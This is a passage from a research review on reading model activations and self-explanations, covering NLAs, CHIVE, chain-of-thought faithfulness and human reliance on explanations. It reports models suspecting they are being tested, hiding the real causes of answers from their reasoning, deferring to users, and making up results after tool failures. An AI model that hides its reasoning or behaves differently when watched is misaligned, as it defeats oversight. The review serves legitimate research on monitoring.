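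In ordinary use, 2 of 50 transcripts from people using Claude for programming counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of suspicious transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

Next, the researchers altered the model's activations. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't, and added this difference to its activations while it worked on six tests. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on all six, and less often when the researchers subtracted the difference instead.

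Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Tests and ordinary use contain different text, and rewriting the prompts also changes the text, so a verbalizer that merely recognised exam-like text would give the same results. Altering the activations is better evidence because the prompt stays the same. It shows that an NLA can detect a change in how strongly the activations represent being tested. It is weaker evidence that a suspicion of being tested affected the unaltered model's behaviour.

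The percentages mean little on their own. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting a test, and these errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would count as suspicious after 50 descriptions. The low figure for ordinary programming suggests that such errors are much rarer, but checking 10 or 500 tokens instead of 50 would still change the percentage. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

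### Turning real prompts into checkable claims

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of internal states help predict or diagnose ordinary behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd replies to real prompts and runs experiments to find what caused them.

The model being studied replies 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a reply shows it. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new replies to each version. Another model answers the question for every reply, and a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause of the behaviour.

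In one case, the prompt contained a short program with a function called randomNum, which takes two values named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. When asked to explain the program, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies.

The model apparently made the error because it relied on the names "max" and "min" rather than the arithmetic. When the investigator agent renamed them to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, with errors in 93% of replies, and a comment explaining what the two values really do still left the rate at 73%.

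CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and it drops claims in between. Renaming the values changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the program changed it by about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. Dropping the claims in between makes it less likely that a label is due to chance, because with 30 replies to each version, chance alone typically changes the difference between two rates near 50% by about 13 points.

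The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigator agent chose to test. The researchers also removed claims that gave only a vague cause, had results that didn't repeat, or involved edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Three tools and no uplift

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. In the baseline condition, it saw only a claim and the transcript of the original conversation, and it gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times:

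- With an activation oracle, it could ask a question about the activations from any part of the transcript.
- With an NLA, it could get descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens per use.
- With a sparse autoencoder, it could get the labels of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens per use.

None of the tools helped the predictor. The scores for Gemma-3-27B below show how often it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google to check whether the result was specific to Opus 4.8.

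| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The small differences for Opus 4.8 could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with the NLA and with the sparse autoencoder. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, even when that model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

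The researchers tried several ways to get a better result, but none produced any uplift. They varied the numbers of tool uses and tokens, and no setting changed Opus 4.8's score by more than 0.012. They rewrote the tools' instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, try to improve them overnight. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once.

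With descriptions from an NLA, Opus 4.8 became more inclined to predict that an edit wouldn't change the behaviour. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't. Overall, it was about two points less accurate with the descriptions than without them.

Some of the changed predictions were real improvements. Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was a leftover from software that reconstructs programs. With only the transcript, the predictor attributed the mistake to the surrounding code and gave a probability of 0.25 that Gemma would repeat it when shown only the snippet. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never the reconstruction software, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. The predictor raised its estimate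 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default did stop the behaviour.

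### Why hidden behaviours are easier to find

The same kinds of tools that failed here had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training to plant a behaviour leaves unusual content in a model's activations. An investigator can look for concepts that appear in the descriptions but not in the conversation. If the conversation is about an omelette recipe and a description mentions biases in reward models, the investigator has reason to look further, even without knowing how the two are connected.

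A secret word that a model avoids saying can be easy to find in descriptions of its activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied twelve models that had learned to hint at a word such as "moon" without saying it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) trained on the original models, which had not learned the secret, stated the word at 14–27% of the positions tested. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, which revealed the word for most of the models.

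The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. A description of Gemma's activations might well mention "max", "min" and a range of numbers, but a reader can already see those in the program. The reader needs to know that the names, not the surrounding code, caused the mistake.

NLA descriptions almost never contain this kind of information. The descriptions that the predictor requested explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token raised the share to only 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour and 30% of those where it didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor had worked out from the transcript.

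Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with a simpler cause. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside the correct option, then one with the symbol beside a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, a judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the symbol had caused the error. After the NLA's early training, neither further training nor a better design improved the judge's results, although both improved results on several other tests.

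The activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt. An activation records one computation on one text, and the effect of a change also depends on the model's weights. In the Dallas example, the researchers had to replace the Texas feature to learn what it did. But Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that the activations contain the causal link and current tools fail to extract it.

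### How far the negative result reaches

In the CHIVE test, the predictor could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict, and changing activations would have come close to doing the same. The test therefore provides no evidence about using an NLA to steer a model with edited text.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some edits may have effects that no one could foresee without trying them. There was at least a little room for improvement, because models the researchers trained on such claims slightly outscored Opus 4.8 on the full set, before vague and unreliable cases were removed.

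The predictors were also much more capable than the models they were studying, so the descriptions may have had less to add. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. A company auditing its strongest model has no stronger model to use as a predictor, so descriptions might help it more than they helped in CHIVE.

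A more basic objection is that CHIVE's questions don't require a tool, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Tools for reading activations matter most where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that CHIVE is still a useful stand-in, because if a tool can't help with causes that researchers can check, they have less reason to trust it on causes that they can't. The argument is strongest where the two kinds of cause are alike, but they can differ. A misleading name is visible in the prompt, whereas an unspoken suspicion might show up in a description as unusual content, as the planted behaviours did.

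### Could someone have guessed the cause anyway?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly recommend NLAs for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. On this view, CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because it gives the predictor a hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. They point out that it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the user's supposed Russian background if it hadn't appeared in the descriptions.

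Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four published NLA case studies. Two were the responses in the wrong language and the misreported tool result. The third was the rhyming couplet, in which Opus 4.6 appeared to plan the word "rabbit" in advance. In the fourth, the model kept giving a wrong answer even though its reasoning reached the right one, apparently because it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

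The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for five possible explanations. The training data of both models ended before the NLA paper came out, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. Each model made ten attempts per case:

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: cause among first three guesses | Opus 4.5: cause among first three guesses |
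|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

So the NLA wasn't needed to think of these causes. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right explanation within 10 to 100 tries, which would make choosing between hypotheses the harder task.

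The test has weaknesses. The researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, so their wording may have given hints. There were also only four cases, and they come from a paper meant to demonstrate the method, so they may be easier to understand than most. And an investigator with a list of guesses still has to decide which one to pursue. In the language case, the descriptions gave some reason to search the training data first. With three guesses that saves little work, but with 100 it could save a lot. Descriptions can only save this work if they help people choose between explanations, and in CHIVE they didn't.

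Guessing also requires someone to have noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues agree that NLAs could be useful for scanning many transcripts for signs of trouble. Bazzani and Mossing say that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned grading. An auditor would already be worried about this, but might not know which transcripts to read.

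Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and many audits involve longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation of neighbouring tokens instead. This worked well for finding passages in which Qwen3-8B had made up a result after a tool failed, because signs of this appeared throughout the passage. It worked badly for secret words, which were mentioned mostly in descriptions of tokens at the start of the model's reply. Averaging can therefore lose a sign that appears at only one token, and someone scanning for an unknown problem won't know in advance how many tokens will show signs of it.

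## Do a model's own explanations help predict what it will do?

The simplest way to get an explanation of a model's answer is to ask the model, since this doesn't require reading its activations and the reply is in ordinary words. These self-explanations help readers predict a model's answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They have helped much less with odd behaviour in real conversations, where people need explanations more.

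A model can explain its answer before or after giving it. If a user asks why it turned down a loan application, the model writes a post-hoc explanation by reading the application and its own decision and giving reasons that fit them. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first and reads that text while it produces the answer, so the text can affect the answer.

The model writes both texts one token at a time, as it writes everything else, and nothing in this process forces the words to match the calculations inside the network that produced the answer. A chain of thought contains the tokens the model wrote, but not the calculations behind them. A model can also reach an answer before it writes any reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did when it ignored the rigged calculator.

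### Reasons that leave out the cause

One way to test a model's explanation of its own answer is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem when they found that hints changed models' answers without the models mentioning them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) describe these models as reading the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

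Researchers can use a planted hint to reveal an omission only when they already know the cause. That same year, Chen and colleagues looked at a wider range of questions in the first test of free-form explanations by counterfactual simulatability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered multi-step general-knowledge questions and judged which of two replies people would prefer. For each explanation, a language model wrote six or ten related questions. Crowd workers inferred the answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers compared it with the answer GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 actually gave.

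People sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict how the model would answer whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't mention turtles. The researchers therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if it followed from the explanation plus common knowledge, and otherwise to mark the question as unpredictable.

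On questions with two possible answers, the answer implied by the model's explanation matched its real answer about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more predictive than post-hoc explanations, because the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, but the difference was small. How convincing people found an explanation was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the explanations more predictive.

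The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because the study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. The figure also leaves out questions that annotators marked as unpredictable, which were at least 40% of the general-knowledge questions. One control did show that the test can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen, the match fell from 83% to 38%.

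### Eighteen models explain their decisions

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline in February 2026. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read short descriptions and chose between two answers. Three of the seven datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). The others covered whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, how a bank's marketing would turn out, and whom a car should spare in a moral dilemma.

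For each original case, Mayne and colleagues found a changed case in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. If the original was an unmarried clerk who works part time, the changed case might be a married clerk who works full time and is otherwise the same. They used 1,000 such pairs from each dataset. Earlier studies had inserted random words, which can produce nonsense, or used edits written by a language model, which sometimes described patients who made no medical sense.

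Five other language models then predicted each answer, first from the original case and the model's answer to it, and then with the explanation added. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

The benefit varied widely by subject. Explanations produced 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset they didn't help or made predictions worse. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

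Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement, while predictors given its explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

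### Would another model's reasons do as well?

An explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations achieved more of the possible improvement in prediction in all five families, but the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, for example, their own explanations achieved 35.9% and the replacements achieved 31.7%.

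The researchers take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it didn't depend on that information. A competent model that also predicts heart disease will probably cite the same symptoms, and its explanation will often be correct for the first model too.

Other explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened between 5.8% and 15.1% of the time, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, and the leading commercial models were mostly between 6% and 9%. One example is GPT-5.2's explanation that it would avoid "active measures" in the dilemma with the car.

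Mayne and colleagues checked whether the misleading explanations were hiding social bias. On the income questions, a change in education made a misleading explanation about one and a half times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts. But the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons in these tasks, and the researchers don't know whether the results would hold for a model with such an incentive.

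### Knowing which way but not how far

Some of the same researchers had published a much more negative result five months earlier. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, to explain their decisions by describing how the input would have to change for the decision to be different. For example, a model might answer that it would rate a patient as low risk if their blood pressure were 110 instead of 135. The researchers could check such claims exactly because they used simplified datasets and had each model classify every possible case.

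When the models could make changes of any size, the changed cases nearly always got the other answer, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, so a high predicted price is unsurprising.

The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, because the models now proposed changes that were too small. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Unstable answers weren't the main cause. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed changes on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

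These results are compatible with the later ones because the first test requires only the direction of a factor's effect, while the second also requires the point at which the answer changes. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk whenever blood pressure is above 128. If its explanation is that 135 is too high, a reader can correctly predict that the same patient at 110 would be low risk. But its output might also falsely state that lowering the pressure to 130 would be enough to change the answer.

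The 2026 study mostly tested knowledge of the direction, because its researchers had sorted numbers into broad bands, such as "normal blood pressure", and readers rarely needed an exact threshold. Even then, the best explanations removed only a little over a third of the errors. A doctor can learn something about whether blood pressure affects a model's predictions by asking the model, but shouldn't rely on the figure it gives for a safe level.

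### Training a model to admit what swayed it

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers could train them to. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought when it helps another model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do on a changed input. In one version, the change is to remove a hint from the question. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer to the original question, then predicts its answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

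Hints don't usually change the answer, so a simulator that always predicted no change would have high accuracy without ever detecting a hint's influence. Hase and Potts therefore use

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

which is 0 for that simulator, because the share it detects is 0.

Training improved results on this measure by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on MMLU, a standard exam-style test. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The improvement also extended to types of hints the model hadn't seen in training.

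In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The user ended the prompt by saying they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but its explanation now showed that it was deferring to the user. It reasoned that most people would disapprove, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

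The gains were much smaller in a second version without planted hints, where a language model wrote related questions, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Predictions improved by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, they improved just as much for a simulator that couldn't see the reasoning, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning hadn't become more informative. Training on questions with hints also didn't help with the general questions, or vice versa.

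A small change to the hints could remove most of the benefit of training. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34 to 72 when the hint favored an answer, but only from 53 to 57 when the hint counted against one, as with a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model seems to have learned to report only one kind of influence.

### Learning to predict one's own behaviour

Other researchers train models on the results of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a model: which inputs activate a feature, what replacing an activation would do, and whether removing part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B", would change the answer. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods.

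After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of features it hadn't seen before scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference labels. An untrained copy using the SelfIE method scored 40, even when the researchers kept the best of five attempts. The reference labels were automatic, so the training can also teach a model their mistakes.

Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise trained models to predict whether their answer would change if a hint were removed. According to their paper's title, such explanations track changes in a model's behaviour even when the training answers stay fixed. This matters because training can change how a model behaves, and the model might then correctly describe its earlier behaviour instead of its current behaviour.

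Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on a broader range of behaviour, using experiments from CHIVE, their system for finding the causes of odd replies. The models learned to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what they had done. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on examples it had produced by investigating its own behaviour.

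The training generalised to new behaviours, including some from a different source of prompts, and brought both models within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on the ranking score from the earlier test of interpretability tools. It also improved their results on planted hints, which it had not targeted. When asked whether removing a user's opinion would change its verdict, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, answered yes in 67% and 12%.

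After training, the larger model still usually answered no, so it recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its ranking score improved because it gave higher probabilities to the right claims than before.

An explanation could be more useful than a prediction about a single edit, since it might point to a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to write reports on the causes of their own behavior and the experiments that supported those explanations.

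This worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at judging whether a planted hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve. It had learned to attribute its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't.

The researchers then gave the reports on new behaviours to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. Reports from the untrained models didn't help any of the five. Reports from the trained models helped the weakest ones but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the reports contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

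The same reports can improve one reader's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose reports point to the right prediction 68% of the time and readers always follow them. A reader who would have been right 60% of the time without them gains 8 percentage points, while one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 12. Real readers don't always follow reports, but those who already predict well still need more accurate reports to benefit than weaker predictors do.

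Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. When a model classifies patients from a short list of symptoms, the reasons are few and usually obvious. CHIVE is designed to find surprising behaviour in long, messy conversations, so an explanation that merely sounds sensible is more likely to be wrong.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

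Self-explanations would be more useful if models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that they can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. If a self-explanation contains only what an outsider could work out from that evidence, a stronger model could explain the behaviour just as well.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test. The researchers train one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first may be using something beyond those examples.

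Binder and colleagues asked about simple properties of short answers, such as whether a number the model would give is even, or what the second letter of its reply would be. Without training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training, they had a clear advantage in predicting themselves. But when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model, the advantage disappeared:

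| Study | Task | Model in question | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether the user can sway the answer | Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Describing features (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |

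Later papers therefore cite the same study for opposite findings. Mayne and colleagues cite it as evidence of self-knowledge, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as failing to find privileged access. Both are right, but the study failed to find privileged access only on questions about hints and follow-ups.

Two further results support the idea that models have some privileged access on the simple tasks. The cross-trained GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at around 35% accuracy, so it didn't just need more examples. The researchers also changed how a self-trained GPT-4o behaved, without giving it any new examples of predictions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22%.

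Binder and colleagues suspect that the model predicts its own answer by simulating it. If asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story, since they can't compose a whole story before writing the first word. If the explanation is right, this ability has little practical use, because anyone can have the model continue the sentence instead.

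*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more general objection that two models can differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better without any introspection. Binder and colleagues partly addressed this by testing pairs of models in both directions. GPT-4o did not beat Llama at predicting Llama, as it should have if it were simply the better predictor. But each model may still learn its own habits more easily because they suit the way it already works.

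Li and colleagues' results suggest that similarity is at least part of the answer. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the model being explained, described that model's features as well as the model itself did. Llama-3.1-70B, though larger and generally more capable, did worse, partly because its activations are a different size and need translating. Better preparation of the translation step raised its score from 64 to 74. An advantage that a close relative shares is useful for building explainers, but it isn't quite what people mean by self-knowledge.

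Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on their broader task with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage with the same pair of models on planted hints, and nobody has established why the results differ. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a broader task needs more training to show it. A model must first learn its general habits, which another model can also learn, before any private information would make a difference.

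The best evidence for privileged access comes from tasks where the model only has to predict a word or a number. There is currently no good reason to prefer a model's own explanation of why it did something in an ordinary conversation to a strong outside reader's explanation.

### What a chain of thought reveals in 2026

Many developers now have other models read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning doesn't need to describe the computation fully for this to work, as long as it reveals those signs. However, Karvonen and colleagues found examples, using prompts with no planted hint, in which a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B left the main cause of its behaviour out of its chain of thought.

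In one case, a user asked the model to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 replies, the model instead wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson, which is how he is usually remembered. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When the investigator replaced his name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 replies. The model hadn't given a false reason, but someone who read its plans for the timeline would not have known that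 it was about to ignore the request.

These cases were hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how often reasoning leaves out the cause. Chains of thought can still help with prediction. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the explanations written for users with the models' reasoning. In CHIVE, Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits better when it could read the reasoning, with a ranking score of 0.87 compared with 0.81 without it, though the two tests used different behaviours.

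The faithfulness of a model's reasoning is also becoming harder to test. Planted hints sway newer models less often, so there are fewer cases in which to check whether a model admits the influence. Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next.

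## Do explanations in words help people, or only make them more confident?

Most tests of whether explanations improve prediction use AI models as readers, because they are fast and cheap. People may respond differently to the same text. They can miss details, draw on their own knowledge, or trust an explanation because it is well written.

In a few experiments, people predict what a model will do. In many more, they answer a question themselves after seeing an AI's answer, and researchers measure whether an explanation helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer "overreliance."

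In experiments on overreliance, the explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is right, not a description of how the model reached it. Many readers don't distinguish the two. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

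### Predicting GPT-4's next answer

Hong and Roth also gave their two-phase test to 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it. For each prediction, the volunteers rated their confidence and wrote a short reason.

With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each phase had 700 predictions, so the gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. The gain in confidence is more than a quarter of the scale.

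The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations can improve some predictions and worsen others. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that a US government programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 wouldn't think most pupils were guaranteed a lunch. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would rate police work as dangerous.

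The AI readers in the same study gained far more than people did, between 15 and 31 points on average, but the gains aren't directly comparable because the AI readers were given a larger set of questions and could decline to guess, while people always had to guess. On one type of question, the weaker AI reader was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error, and that part of the AI readers' gain came from declining less often.

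On the questions that people also answered, the AI reader agreed with the person only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. That is not much better than chance, since there were only two possible answers. AI readers may therefore be a poor guide to how people would do. The large tests of activation descriptions also used AI readers, so they don't show how well people would predict with the same descriptions.

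### Sentences instead of a table or a picture

Before today's language models existed, researchers were trying to make explanations friendlier by putting them into words. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, studied a neural network that had refused an application for credit. LIME, a standard tool, estimated how much each fact about the applicant influenced the decision. Sixteen people saw these estimates as a table of numbers, and 23 saw them in sentences that software generated from the table.

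People who read the sentences rated their understanding at 4.35 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for those who saw the table. But when asked which facts had counted in the applicant's favour, they chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 90% for the table group. People with the table could find those facts by looking for the numbers without a minus sign.

The sentences did help people recognise that the decision hadn't been close. However, the text stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal, while readers of the table had to add up the numbers themselves and might have done just as well with an extra row for the total. The experiment was very small and covered a single decision.

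*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more favourable result from 2025. Martens and colleagues had a language model turn the output of SHAP, another tool that scores each input's influence, into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw output in 93% of cases. They also tended to do much better on tests of how well they understood the reasoning of the model being explained, although the stories didn't change how often they agreed with it. Raw SHAP output is hard for a layperson to read, so it was easy to improve on.

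Written explanations have done less well when compared with pictures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people on ten difficult visual puzzles, in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver chooses the missing panel. Twenty people worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, either on its own or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the probability it gave to each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

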